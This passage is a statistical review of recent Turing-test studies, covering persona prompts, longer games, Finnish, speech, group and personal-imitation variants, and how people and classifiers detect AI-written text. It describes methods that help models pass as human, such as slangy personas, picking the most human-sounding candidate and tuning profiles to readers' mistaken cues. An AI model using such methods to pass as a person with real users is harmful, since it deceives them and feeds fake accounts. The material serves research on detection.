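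Each interrogator questioned four machines. One was GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt, and another was LLaMa-3.1-405B, an openly available model from Meta, with the same prompt. The third was one of these two models without the persona. The fourth was a control, either ELIZA or OpenAI's older GPT-4o without the persona. Jones and Bergen chose the persona and the two main models after testing five prompts and seven models.

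Overall, the persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36 to 73 per cent and LLaMa's from 38 to 56. GPT-4o won 21 per cent of its games, close to ELIZA's 23. The students were harder to fool than the Prolific workers, whichever machine they faced:

| Machine | Wins against students | Wins against Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 74 of 107 (69%) | 111 of 147 (76%) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 49 of 108 (45%) | 90 of 139 (65%) |
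| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 14 of 53 (26%) | 33 of 70 (47%) |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 18 of 65 (28%) | 32 of 76 (42%) |
| ELIZA | 11 of 60 (18%) | 20 of 73 (27%) |
| GPT-4o without persona | 9 of 54 (17%) | 18 of 71 (25%) |

### Working through the counts

Jones and Bergen say that both models pass with the persona prompt, but the evidence is much weaker for LLaMa, which won 49 of its 108 games against the students.

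Suppose the students had been guessing. In *n* games, the machine would win *n*/2 on average, with a standard deviation of √*n*/2. For 108 games, that is 54 wins, give or take about 5.2. LLaMa's distance from the average, measured in standard deviations, was

z = (49 − 54) / 5.2 = −0.96

A shortfall at least this large would occur by luck about 17 per cent of the time. Jones and Bergen report the same z but give a probability of 0.08, which doesn't match it. Both figures are above the usual 5 per cent cut-off, so LLaMa's win rate was "not significantly below chance", and the model passed.

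This doesn't establish that its true win rate was 50 per cent. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well, is

0.454 ± 1.96 × √(0.454 × 0.546 / 108)

or roughly 36 to 55 per cent. At the bottom of that range, students would be picking the real person in nearly two games out of three. GPT-4.5 won about 36 per cent of its games without the persona prompt, and Jones and Bergen treat that as falling short.

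The verdict also depends heavily on the number of games played. LLaMa would have failed if it had won 45 of its 108 games instead of 49, or if it had kept winning at the same rate for about 320 games, because the larger sample would have made the same shortfall from 50% significant. Even the models without the persona met the criterion against Prolific workers, with 33 wins in 70 games and 32 in 76. An experimenter would need nearly 400 games to show that a machine was within five percentage points of parity, even if the machine won exactly half of them.

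GPT-4.5 won 111 of its 147 games against Prolific workers. If the interrogators had been guessing, it would have won 73.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 6.1. Its total was about six standard deviations above that, which would happen by luck less than one time in a billion. The confidence interval for its win rate runs from about 69 to 82 per cent, well above half. This result is firmer than LLaMa's pass against the students, which more games could easily have turned into a failure. Each interrogator met this version of GPT-4.5 only once, so a few unusually gullible people can't have produced the total by playing repeatedly.

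Careless interrogators can't explain it either. Suppose a fraction *g* of verdicts are coin tosses and the machine wins a share *w* of the rest. Its overall win rate is then

*g*/2 + (1 − *g*)*w*

ELIZA won 23 per cent of its games, so up to 46 per cent of verdicts could have been random if every attentive interrogator identified it as the machine. Random verdicts pull every machine's win rate towards 50 per cent, which would raise a weak machine's rate and lower GPT-4.5's. If some verdicts were random, attentive interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over the real person more than 73 per cent of the time.

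### Longer games

Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, complained that the five-minute test set the bar artificially low, and that fooling many people some of the time "doesn't mean you could fool a trained judge for hours". Temtsin and colleagues had objected to the same limit in earlier experiments, arguing that a short limit makes interrogators feel less need to examine the witnesses closely. When they set no time limit, only 4 of 74 games ended within five minutes, and the median game against the computer took about 12 minutes.

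Jones and Bergen responded by repeating the experiment with 205 new Prolific workers, a 15-minute limit and no option to finish early. Across the 396 games, the median conversation had 22 messages, nearly three times as many as before. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 took its place with the same persona. GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games (59 per cent), LLaMa won 84 of 151 (56 per cent) and ELIZA won 16 of 95 (17 per cent).

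Both language models passed again. GPT-5 also narrowly beat the human witnesses. After Jones and Bergen corrected for running several tests, the probability of such a result by chance was 0.05, the usual cut-off for statistical significance. This result is much weaker than GPT-4.5's in the short games. The drop from 76 to 59 per cent could come from the extra time, the change of model, or both.

LLaMa and ELIZA allow a cleaner comparison because they were tested in both versions. Against Prolific workers, LLaMa's win rate was 65 per cent in the short games and 56 per cent in the long ones, while ELIZA's was 27 and 17 per cent. Either fall could be due to chance, and the interrogators were different people, but both rates fell by about ten points, so I wouldn't be surprised if the extra time helped the interrogators. Within the short experiment, interrogators were also more accurate in the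 longer games against LLaMa, although the number of messages made no difference in the 15-minute games.

Fifteen minutes is within the 14 to 23 minutes that Temtsin and colleagues themselves suggest for a test against the 50 per cent benchmark. Their data don't show that unlimited time exposed GPT-4-Turbo, since the length of a game had no significant effect on whether interrogators were right. But interrogators misidentified the computer only once, so such an effect would have been almost impossible to detect. No one has yet tried Marcus's test of several hours, which Jones and Bergen agree might be more exacting.

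### What interrogators asked

Jones and Bergen found that interrogators made small talk about daily life or personal details in 61 per cent of the five-minute games. They asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half of the games. They asked outright whether the witness was human in 19 per cent, and tested its awareness of its situation, such as the weather or the look of the game's interface, in 13 per cent. Only 12 per cent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined.

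Interrogators were most often right when they used one of two rarer approaches, which were typing something bizarre, such as nonsense words or random letters, and using the trick prompts known as jailbreaks. These methods may not have caused the success, because the people who thought of them may have been better interrogators anyway.

Some questions seem to have become less useful for telling humans from models. In the 2024 experiment, interrogators who asked about human experiences were right 75 per cent of the time, and those who asked about logic or maths were right 78 per cent. In the later experiment, questions about human experiences were among the least useful. The format had changed as well as the models, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable.

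The students asked more logic and maths questions than the Prolific workers, who more often asked about emotions or invited the witness to say something taboo. This difference explains only part of the students' advantage, because they did better with all but one of the strategies. The students also had more in common with their human witnesses, and Jones and Bergen suggest that shared knowledge, such as where to get lunch on campus, may have helped.

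When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned style (27 per cent of reasons), such as a typo or a "humanly" turn of phrase. Another 23 per cent of reasons concerned the flow of the conversation. Many people said they could just tell. The reasons that most often went with correct verdicts were more specific, and concerned either how directly a witness dealt with questions, for example whether it kept answering with a question of its own, or something the witness didn't know. Judging by style is especially risky here because the persona prompt tells the model to use slang.

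### Better judges

The interrogators had no special training, and critics have objected both to this and to the lack of any incentive to judge well. The Prolific workers were paid and the students received course credit, but Jones and Bergen leave incentives for good judging to future experiments. They accept that higher stakes might make people more careful and that practice with feedback might make them better judges.

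There is little evidence that knowing about AI helps people identify the machine. In the later experiments, people who said they knew more about language models, or who used chatbots more often, were no more accurate. In the public game of 2023, people who knew more about the models had a small advantage, and those who had played more games had a clearer one. Experts were never recruited as a group, so we can infer little from these results about how well they would do.

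The difference between the two populations is a better argument for the critics. With nearly the same prompt, LLaMa won 65 per cent of its games against Prolific workers and 45 per cent against students, a gap of about three standard errors. It clearly beat the workers but may have lost to the students. If switching to undergraduates can make that much difference, switching to trained interrogators could plausibly make more. GPT-4.5 had a larger margin, winning 69 per cent of its games even against the students.

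### How much the persona does

Marcus also objects that the model had to be coached to sound like a shy, slangy young person, so that its success is "still in no small part about the tricks". He compares the model to Eugene Goostman, whose childish persona made its evasions seem excusable.

The persona helped both models, but it helped GPT-4.5 more. Without it, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa had almost the same win rate. With it, GPT-4.5 gained 41 percentage points against the students and 33 against the Prolific workers, while LLaMa gained about 19 and 18. Both models were given the same description of a shy person who uses slang, so GPT-4.5 was evidently much better at turning it into a convincing person. Similarly, in the 2023 game, GPT-4 reached 49.7 per cent with the best persona, but GPT-3.5 reached only 14.

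This answers Marcus better than Jones and Bergen's other point, that every AI system needs some kind of instructions. But they still tested only one persona in the main experiment. Another might have done better or worse, and nobody knows which parts of this one affected the results.

Without the persona, GPT-4o won 21 per cent of its games and GPT-4.5 won 36 per cent, while ELIZA won 23 per cent. Marcus writes that ChatGPT without the persona "gets beaten by ELIZA". This fits GPT-4o's result, but the two programs never played each other, and a gap of two points is far too small to show that either was better. Jones and Bergen found no significant difference between GPT-4.5 without the persona and ELIZA in either population. If the two populations are combined, however, the gap is a little over two standard errors, so GPT-4.5 probably did better than ELIZA.

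It's striking that ELIZA, a keyword program from the 1960s, came anywhere near a modern language model. Marcus takes this as a sign that the test measures gullibility. ELIZA won about a quarter of its games in these experiments, which does give a rough idea of how often a program can win because of people's gullibility, carelessness and mistaken ideas about AI. GPT-4.5 with the persona won three times as many. Marcus adds that the researcher Toby Ord had quickly pointed out weaknesses in the paper's details.

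### Newer models

GPT-5.2 is the newest model in these live tests. In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen (*Cultural Competence in Context*, 2026) had it write its own role prompt for untimed three-party games in Finnish. Of the interrogators' 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct. That is a pass by the usual criterion, but with so few games the interrogators' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 31 to 64 per cent.

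Other researchers have changed the format of the game. *Human or Machine?* (2026) uses speech instead of text, and *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) puts 17 people and 19 models into group discussions where everyone is both judge and witness. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) test whether a model can pass for a particular person in front of that person's friends. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) uses 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's original games to see whether language models can identify the machine.

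## Tests changed in language, medium, group or target

The models that Jones and Bergen tested passed in English, in typed text, and without having to imitate a specific person. Other researchers have changed these conditions to see whether models still pass. Their results should be interpreted with some care, because studies that changed the language or medium usually also changed the model, the prompt and the kind of judge.

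### The same game in Finnish

Segersven and Henttonen expected GPT-5.2 to fail when they ran the three-party test in Finnish. Models learn from much less Finnish than English, and spoken Finnish differs considerably from the written standard. Finns also use AI a lot, so they might know how it typically responds. In earlier imitation games between people, even Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

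Each of the 36 participants played interrogator and witness at the same time. Interrogators typed a question, saw one answer from GPT-5.2 and one from another participant, chose the one they thought was human, and gave a reason and a confidence rating. They did this at least three times before giving a final verdict, and a game took between 30 and 100 minutes. GPT-5.2 had written its own persona from a short description of the experiment. The persona was a Finn aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, forgets details and sometimes dodges questions. The model evidently worked out for itself how to seem human, which Bergen had suggested models might be poor at doing.

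The researchers treated verdicts with the lowest confidence rating as undecided and calculated

identification ratio = (correct − incorrect) ÷ all verdicts

The ratio is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if there are as many right verdicts as wrong ones. The final verdicts were 17 right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided, giving a ratio of 0.03. The verdicts after single questions were 66 right, 70 wrong and 42 undecided, giving a ratio of −0.02.

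Half of the interrogators began by judging the witnesses' language, which was the worst approach. For example, one interrogator asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. One witness said not to worry so much about what others think, in casual Finnish with a comma missing. The other recommended taking up exercise sooner and buying Bitcoin at 18. The interrogator wrongly chose the first witness as the human because of the missing comma and the spoken verb form "mee". Sixteen participants cited colloquial language as a sign of a human in 23 verdicts, of which only 2 were right, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided. By contrast, in games where people imitate members of another group, language has usually been the best way to spot the imitator.

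Dropping this misconception as a cue would have helped interrogators a little but wouldn't have exposed the model. Without those 23 verdicts, they would still have been right only 64 times and wrong 55. Questions about memories, tastes and feelings did slightly better than chance, with a ratio of 0.14. Attempts to exploit the known weaknesses of language models reached 0.29, but with only 24 verdicts, this fell just short of statistical significance. These differences are rough, because the two researchers who classified the verdicts initially disagreed about 39 per cent of them.

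Segersven and Henttonen argue that the outcome of a Turing test reflects the setting as well as the model. It depends on the prompt, how well the model knows a particular social world, whether members of the group share signs by which they recognise each other, and what they believe AI can do. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) describes an extreme case in which the interrogators and the human witnesses have no common language. The interrogators would understand the people's answers no better than the machine's, so any machine would pass. The Finnish participants could presumably recognise good colloquial Finnish, but they wrongly thought that a model couldn't write it.

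The model was instructed to match the length of the human's answer, which probably helped it. Gaskell, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of ChatGPT's conversational pragmatics in a Turing test*, found that ChatGPT often broke basic principles of conversation, including saying the right amount, so length might otherwise have been a clue. Because the experiment had no English version of the same game for comparison, it can't show how much harder Finnish is for a model, only that these interrogators couldn't catch GPT-5.2 in Finnish.

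### Questions from rock climbers

*Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?* (Segersven and Arminen, 2025) reports a pilot study with a much narrower group, rock climbers. They asked whatever they thought would distinguish ChatGPT-4 from a fellow climber. The model passed in several areas of climbing talk but failed on physical experience. Segersven and Henttonen write that it used the slang and got the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

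French had predicted that a machine without a body would give itself away like this, whereas Jones and Bergen found questions about human experience to be among the least useful. The results may differ because of who was asking. A general interrogator will probably accept any believable description of being frightened, but a climber knows what fear on a rock face is like and may notice that a description is generic. ChatGPT-4 is several generations old and nobody has repeated the pilot with a newer model, so this possible weakness is worth investigating but not yet established.

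### Speech

*Human or Machine?* tests systems that listen and reply aloud. The researchers recorded volunteers talking with nine of them, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in Chinese or English. Another 397 people listened to recordings, mostly 20 to 60 seconds long, and made 2,968 judgments about whether the second speaker was human. They were judging other people's conversations and couldn't ask questions of their own.

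No system came close to passing. In Chinese, listeners judged the systems to be human 10 to 23 per cent of the time, depending on the system, and real speakers 70 per cent of the time. In English, the figures were 7 to 31 per cent for the systems and 87 per cent for real speakers. But the combined rate for real speakers across both languages was also 70 per cent, so nearly all the judgments of real speakers must have been of Chinese recordings, and the English figures probably rest on very few judgments.

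The researchers also had speech synthesisers read out scripts, some adapted from real conversations and others written by GPT-4o. Listeners took the Chinese versions for human 37 per cent of the time. A synthetic voice was apparently enough to make people suspicious of fairly natural dialogue, and they took the conversational systems for human even less often. Annotators rated the recordings on 18 features and scored the systems close to people on memory and logic, but low on rhythm, stress and emotion. They also marked the systems down for agreeing, thanking and apologising too much. These ratings aren't entirely independent evidence, because experts who knew which speakers were machines later revised 29 per cent of them.

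Brief instructions, as well as the voice, may have contributed to the systems' failure. The instructions were at most a few sentences long, such as to play a friend who had just come back from Europe, and in some conversations the system had no role to play. In text, a detailed persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. Nobody tested the same systems on the same conversations in writing, so the effect of the voice alone is unknown.

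The task also made listeners suspicious in a way that ordinary callers are not. *The conversational action test* compares telephone service calls handled by artificial agents with similar calls between people. It argues that trying to "detect" an AI in these routine calls is confused, and that researchers should study how the agent gets through the call.

In the speech test, the listeners most experienced with AI were right 79 per cent of the time and the least experienced 64 per cent, but Jones and Bergen found no such advantage in their later text games.

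The researchers then gave 430 of the recordings to nine general-purpose models that accept audio, and to a machine judge they had trained for the job:

| Judge | Correct on human speakers | Correct on conversational systems | Correct on synthesised scripts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 84% | 64% | 73% |
| Nine general models, average | 62% | 40% | 31% | 45% |
| Specially trained judge | 95% | 97% | 93% | 96% |

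Only a third of the recordings had human speakers, so a judge that answered "machine" every time would have scored 67 per cent. Several of the general models were heavily biased towards answering "human". GPT-4o's audio model called almost everything human, and recognised 96 per cent of the human speakers but less than 1 per cent of the synthesised scripts. If human and machine recordings count equally, people average 72 per cent and the models 49 per cent, so on average the models couldn't tell the two apart.

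The trained judge scores a recording on the 18 features and bases its verdict on those scores. Its 96 per cent shows that people missed a lot of evidence in the recordings. It learned from the ratings that the experts had corrected, but a version that learned from the original ratings still reached 88 per cent.

### Rooms where everyone is a suspect

*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* describes a game with no fixed roles. Four participants, named A to D, chat in a room for three minutes about anything they like. Each participant, human or machine, then names the humans in the room without knowing how many there are. Seventeen people took part, along with 19 models built from four fairly small, freely available models. The people were 72 per cent accurate and the models 47 per cent.

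It is unclear what these percentages measure. The paper says that an answer was correct only if it named every human and nobody else, which random guessing would achieve one time in eight. But it also reports that only half of the participants picked as human were human, and that people identified 66 per cent of the humans. With so many wrong picks, it's unlikely that 72 per cent of the answers were correct by that definition.

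The figures fit together much better if accuracy counts a separate verdict on each participant. Half of the participants picked as human were machines, so the number of machines picked equals the number of humans correctly picked. Adding the humans whom people missed makes the total number of errors equal to the number of humans. An accuracy of 72 per cent would then mean that 28 per cent of the participants judged were human, and calling everybody a machine would also have scored 72 per cent. People still weren't guessing, since on this reading they picked 66 per cent of the humans and only about 25 per cent of the machines.

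Some clues were easy to spot. People wrote about five words per message, while the models wrote more than three times as many words and sent about three and a half times as many messages. People also made roughly twice as many spelling mistakes as the models. A stricter prompt could have removed most of these differences, so the result is weak evidence on whether group conversation is harder for a machine than private conversation.

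### Passing as one particular person

A machine can also be tested on imitating a more specific target than people in general. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026), a model has to pass for another model, and may first question a copy of that model without limit. Wellyanto and colleagues had a machine imitate one particular man and asked his friends to judge.

The Personal Imitation Game has a target, an impersonator who pretends to be the target, and an interrogator who knows the target. All three chat in one room for up to ten minutes about how to handle an imaginary emergency, such as a baby elephant on the roof of a skyscraper. The rules forbid unrelated personal questions, because a question about last year's birthday present would immediately reveal the impersonator.

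The researchers first ran the game with people only, in ten groups of three who knew each other well. Interrogators found the target in 17 of 30 rounds, a score that guessing could produce. The closest group got all three rounds wrong, while the next two closest got all of theirs right. With so few groups this could easily be luck, but closeness would plausibly help the impersonator as well as the interrogator.

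The machine imitated the paper's lead author using Gemini 1.5 Pro without further training. For each reply, software searched an archive of 434,085 chat messages, sent and received over about ten years, and added the 50 most relevant extracts to the prompt. The prompt also contained his personality test results, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. Twenty of his friends took part, all men who had known him for between two and thirteen years, and none knew that an AI was involved.

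In ten rounds, the system took the author's place while a friend tried to impersonate him, and interrogators chose the system in seven. In another twenty rounds, the system competed with the author himself, and interrogators chose the author in thirteen.

If the interrogators had guessed at random, one side or the other would have won at least 7 of 10 rounds about 34 per cent of the time, and at least 13 of 20 about 26 per cent of the time. One side would have needed to win at least 9 of 10 rounds, or 15 of 20, for the result to be statistically significant at the usual level. If friends really would choose the system over a human impersonator 70 per cent of the time, the system would win nine or more of ten rounds only about 15 per cent of the time. It would take about 50 rounds to have a good chance of detecting an advantage of that size.

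The samples were small, but the system's true win rate against the friends was probably between 40 and 89 per cent, so it is unlikely to be a much worse impersonator than they are. Its true win rate against the author was probably between 18 and 57 per cent, which means friends might choose the real man four times out of five or might be unable to tell the two apart. Wellyanto and colleagues therefore offer the ranking (author first, then system, then friends) as a hypothesis to test.

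The design could also have affected the contest with the author. He played two games at once, which may have made him seem less like himself, and his friends had already chatted with the system in his place. When asked afterwards, only 6 of the 20 said they had suspected that a player might be an AI. Friends who noticed something wrong mentioned too many emojis and a greeting repeated three times in the same format. One had called the other player incompetent and got no reaction, whereas the real man "would've pushed back".

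### Friends and strangers

*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether friends are harsher judges than strangers when judging imitations of a particular person. A volunteer supplied about ten years of private messages and answered 60 questions. A small language model produced five rival answers to each question, using different methods of imitation. Seven friends and five strangers ranked the answers by how likely they were to come from the volunteer, and the strangers relied on a short profile of the volunteer.

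Friends put the real answer first more often than any of the imitations. Strangers significantly preferred one method's answers to the real ones, but friends rated that method among the worst. It looked up relevant memories from the volunteer's messages but had no training on how the volunteer wrote. Asked whether big cities or small towns were more appealing, the volunteer simply chose big cities. The model's answer leaned towards cities but mentioned sometimes wanting the quiet of a small town. Almost anyone could give a balanced answer like this, which may be why it satisfies strangers.

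Friends were most impressed by methods that combined training on the volunteer's messages with looking up old ones. The training mainly helped with style in everyday chat, and looking up old messages helped with opinions. But the study had only one volunteer and twelve judges, who read finished answers and couldn't ask follow-up questions. The significance tests also treat each ranking as independent, although every judge supplied many, so the results are less certain than they appear.

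*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) used live conversation and more targets (12 people). Its 114 participants had three-minute chats with either a person they knew or a model imitating that person. The best system was a small Llama model trained on the target's messages, with a searchable memory of the target's life. Participants judged it to be the real person in 44 per cent of 108 chats, and accepted the actual person in 71 per cent of 285 chats. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the memory and a sample of the target's messages but no special training, was judged to be the real person in 25 per cent of its chats.

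Claude's low score may not conflict with the Personal Imitation Game, where an untrained model did fairly well, because the two tests differed in what participants knew and could ask. Shi and colleagues told participants what the study was about and let them ask anything, and the participants did well by asking about recent events or where the other person was at that moment. The author's friends weren't looking for a machine, and they had to keep to the baby elephant.

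*IMPersona* had no group of strangers, so it can't confirm that acquaintances are harder to fool. Among the acquaintances it tested, those who often texted the target were better at spotting the imitation, while siblings and close friends who rarely texted the target struggled. People with experience of AI also did better.

### Shared background, voice and familiarity

A shared background seems to help interrogators only when it includes something a model can't learn from text. Models turned out to be able to learn Finnish slang that way, and they may soon learn enough about the fear of falling. Local knowledge is more likely to help. Jones and Bergen's students did better as interrogators than their online workers, possibly because the students could ask about lunch on campus.

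The gap between machines and people was widest in speech, but it may also be the first to close. Developers are trying to improve rhythm and emotional tone anyway, and the systems tested date from 2025 or earlier.

The evidence is strongest for familiarity, because Guo and colleagues had friends and strangers rank the same answers. But if familiarity comes mostly from reading someone's messages, a model trained on those messages has much the same advantage. Friends would still know about things that are absent from the messages or whose significance the model misses. In the Personal Imitation Game, one friend recognised the author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. The system had access to the same conversation but didn't follow up on the reference.

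## Judging finished text, by people and by machines

The friends who ranked finished answers could notice when something seemed off but couldn't ask another question to check. This is the main weakness of a static test, in which the judge reads existing text. The judge is limited to the questions somebody else asked and usually can't see how long the witness took to reply. But experimenters can show the same text to dozens of people and to machines, then compare their verdicts directly. Static tests also resemble ordinary life online, where far more people read a public discussion than take part in it.

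### Reading other people's interrogations

In 2024 Rathi and colleagues gave transcripts of earlier Turing tests to new judges. They call this a displaced test when a person reads the transcript and an inverted test when a model does. The original interrogators had been right 65 per cent of the time, while the human readers scored 16 percentage points lower, no better than guessing. This suggests that asking the questions matters a great deal, though the readers and interrogators came from different populations, which could also explain the gap.

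The researchers therefore repeated the experiment in 2025 with a single population. In all, 111 undergraduates played 616 two-party games, and another 50 participants each read 50 of the transcripts. GPT-4o read them too. The last column of this table averages the scores on people and on machines, so that both count equally:

| Judge | Correct on people | Correct on machines | Correct overall | Average of people and machines |
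|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interrogators | 71% | 60% | 64% | 65.5% |
| Human readers | 73% | 53% | 60% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 25% | 49% | 58.5% |

The overall accuracy figures are a little misleading because 64 per cent of the witnesses were machines, so a judge who always answered "machine" would have matched the interrogators' accuracy. GPT-4o's overall accuracy was close to chance, but it could tell people from machines to some extent, mainly because it recognised ELIZA 84 per cent of the time. Its main problem was that it judged 81 per cent of all witnesses to be human.

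The interrogators' lead over the readers shrank to four points, which was not statistically significant. The reported test statistic implies a margin of error of about nine points, so the data would fit a real advantage of ten points but probably not one of 16. The interrogators may not have known which questions to ask.

GPT-4o also appeared as a witness. Readers judged it human 84 per cent of the time when it used a persona that wrote informally and made spelling mistakes, but only 30 per cent of the time when it was simply instructed to seem human. They judged real people human 73 per cent of the time and correctly identified ELIZA as a machine 88 per cent of the time. A persona that convinces the person in the conversation evidently also convinces people who only read the transcript, which is relevant to concerns about fake accounts on public forums.

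Stuart Watt proposed the inverted test in 1996 to find out whether a machine attributes minds to others as people do. A machine would therefore pass by making the same mistakes as human judges, not by being more accurate. GPT-4o didn't pass by that standard either. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among the human readers was 0.54, and agreement between GPT-4o and their majority verdicts was 0.27.

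### Cues that mislead readers

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, worked out which cues readers use to identify AI-generated text and whether those cues are reliable. In six experiments, 4,600 people read self-descriptions like those in job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb listings. Some came from real websites and others from language models of the GPT-3 generation. In the three main experiments, participants identified the source correctly 50 to 52 per cent of the time. Paying them for correct answers or telling them after each answer whether they were right made no real difference.

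Participants agreed with one another slightly more often than chance would produce. Since they were hardly ever better than chance at telling human writing from machine writing, they must have shared some mistaken ideas. Jakesch and colleagues measured features of each text and compared how each feature affected people's verdicts with how often it actually went with machine authorship.

Participants underused some valid cues. Repetitive texts were 47 per cent more likely to be machine-written, but participants were only 8 per cent more likely to call them so. Participants also tended to attribute grammatical errors, long words and unusual word pairs to a machine, although all of these were more common in human writing. They took mentions of family and the use of "I" as signs of a human author, but neither helped to distinguish human from machine writing. A simple rule based on whether other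 readers had found a text nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8 per cent of the time, so the texts did contain some usable evidence.

A program can learn the mistakes that readers share. Jakesch and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which texts participants would take for human, then used them to produce machine-written profiles that fitted those expectations. New participants judged these profiles human 65.7 per cent of the time, compared with 51.7 per cent for profiles written by people, a result the researchers called "more human than human". The method worked even though the classifiers had been only about 58 per cent accurate at predicting any single verdict.

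Writing about family takes no extra intelligence, so this is a clear case of a machine seeming more human without improving in any other way. These cues are probably out of date, since current models seldom write nonsense, but people have continued to make the same underlying mistake. In the Finnish games, interrogators took colloquial language as a sign of a person and were nearly always wrong.

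### The computational Turing test

A judge without preconceptions about how machines write might do better. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) replaced the human reader with a set of statistical measurements. They did so because social scientists increasingly use language models to simulate people, and often check the simulation only by asking someone whether it sounds right.

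They collected real replies from X, Bluesky and the politics section of Reddit, and had nine openly available models write one-sentence replies to the same posts in the style of particular users. The test then had three parts:

1. **Detectability.** They mixed the machine replies with an equal number of human ones and trained a classifier on part of the mixture. The classifier was based on BERT, a small language model that is good at sorting text. Its accuracy on replies it had not seen is the score, and 50 per cent would mean that it could find no difference.
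2. **Similarity of meaning.** Another program turned each reply into a list of numbers, or vector, that represents its meaning. For a machine reply *u* and the user's real reply *v*, the similarity is *u·v* / (|*u*||*v*|), which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated.
3. **Style and topic.** A second classifier used only features that a person can interpret, such as word length, emojis and how toxic the language was. The researchers also compared how often human and machine replies touched on 194 topics and emotions.

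When the prompt described a persona, which is the usual method, the classifier was right at least 85 per cent of the time for every model on every platform. Pagan and colleagues then tried to make the replies harder to detect. Adding ten examples of the user's own writing lowered accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding relevant earlier posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. Further training on users' replies made some models harder to detect and others easier. The best combinations lowered accuracy to between 75 and 85 per cent for the least detectable models.

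Finally, they generated 20 replies to each post and kept the one that a separate classifier rated most human. This usually lowered detection accuracy by another 5 to 10 points. They put overall accuracy at 70 to 80 per cent, still far above chance. Some of the remaining differences were emotional. Toxicity remained a useful clue, and on X and Reddit it became more important as the replies improved in other ways.

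The persona description alone barely changed how well the classifier detected the replies, and sometimes made them easier to detect. In the live games, by contrast, a persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. The persona prompts were different, but so far personas seem to change something that people notice but classifiers don't detect.

Pagan and colleagues also found that models trained to act as assistants were easier to detect than base models, which lack that training, but only the Llama and Mistral families included both kinds. They suggest that the training makes a model's style more regular, which is plausible. They report that larger models were no more human-like, but this finding rests on one model with 70 billion parameters, which did no better than models about a tenth of its size. That is weak evidence about the much larger commercial models that people use every day.

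### Sounding human and saying the same thing

Pagan and colleagues regard the trade-off between human-likeness and meaning as perhaps their most important result. On Reddit, the best prompting methods made replies harder to detect as machine-written, but typical similarity to the real reply fell from 0.25 to 0.20. Choosing the most human-sounding of 20 candidates gave a similarity of 0.19. Choosing the candidate closest to the real reply raised similarity to 0.36 but did not reliably make the text harder to detect.

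The evidence for a conflict between sounding human and preserving meaning is weaker than it first appears. The two ways of choosing picked the same candidate 5 to 10 per cent of the time, and chance alone would give 5 per cent. If human-sounding replies had to sacrifice meaning, the two would agree less often than chance. The two qualities therefore look roughly unrelated among the candidates, so selecting for one does not help with the other. The drop from 0.25 to 0.20 came earlier, from the change in prompting.

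A low similarity score is also hard to interpret, because two people may well reply differently to the same post and the test doesn't measure how similar two human replies would be. Choosing the candidate closest to the real reply requires having that reply, so researchers can't use that method to predict what a person would say. Still, a researcher who wants simulated voters to hold the right opinions can't assume that more natural wording will make those opinions more accurate.

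### Chatbots as interrogators

GPT-4o had to read other people's questions, so a chatbot might do better if it asked its own. Four researchers at Université Paris Cité tested this with seven models from 2025, including GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *When machines judge humanness*. The paper appeared in the journal Computers in Human Behavior Reports, according to Inc. Russia. Each model could ask a hidden partner up to ten questions and was told that the partner might lie.

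The partners were 20 volunteers and the same seven models. Every model questioned every volunteer, which gave 140 tests with a human partner. Another 98 tests had a machine partner. Half of these 98 used a short instruction to behave like a person, and the other half used a detailed persona of a 21-year-old runner who plays jazz trumpet and sometimes makes typing errors.

The interrogators identified the machine in 3 of the 98 tests, and all three used the short instruction. Inc. Russia reports that they recognised those three by their overly neat, structured answers. With the persona, the machines' answers averaged 39 words, and the humans' averaged 38. According to Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026), the interrogators correctly identified the volunteers in 123 of their 140 tests.

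This could be the same bias that GPT-4o showed, since a judge who calls nearly everyone human will recognise most people and miss most machines. But the Paris interrogators also estimated how likely each partner was to be human, and their estimates averaged 0.88 for machines and 0.78 for people. Greater suspicion would therefore have led them to label more people than machines as machines. If the 17 remaining verdicts on volunteers were all "machine", the interrogators judged 12 per cent of the people and 3 per cent of the machines to be machines.

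The interrogators asked most often about emotions, memory and behaviour, and usually justified their verdicts by how authentic the partner's personality or feelings seemed. A persona supplies plenty of all these. However, the study used only one detailed persona and few volunteers. Qubit also points out that the models were more than a year old when the press reported the results.

### Any model as judge or target

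The Paris interrogators almost never recognised a machine that was posing as a person, but a model might still recognise its own kind. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* defines a test in which the target of the imitation can be anything that exchanges messages. Let A and B be two such agents. A copy of B acts as the judge. Half the time its hidden partner is another copy of B, and half the time it is A, with instructions to imitate B. If *p*(A, B) is the probability that the judge answers correctly, A passes against B when

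*p*(A, B) ≤ ½ + *ε*

where *ε* is a small allowance above guessing. Turing's test is roughly the case in which B is a person.

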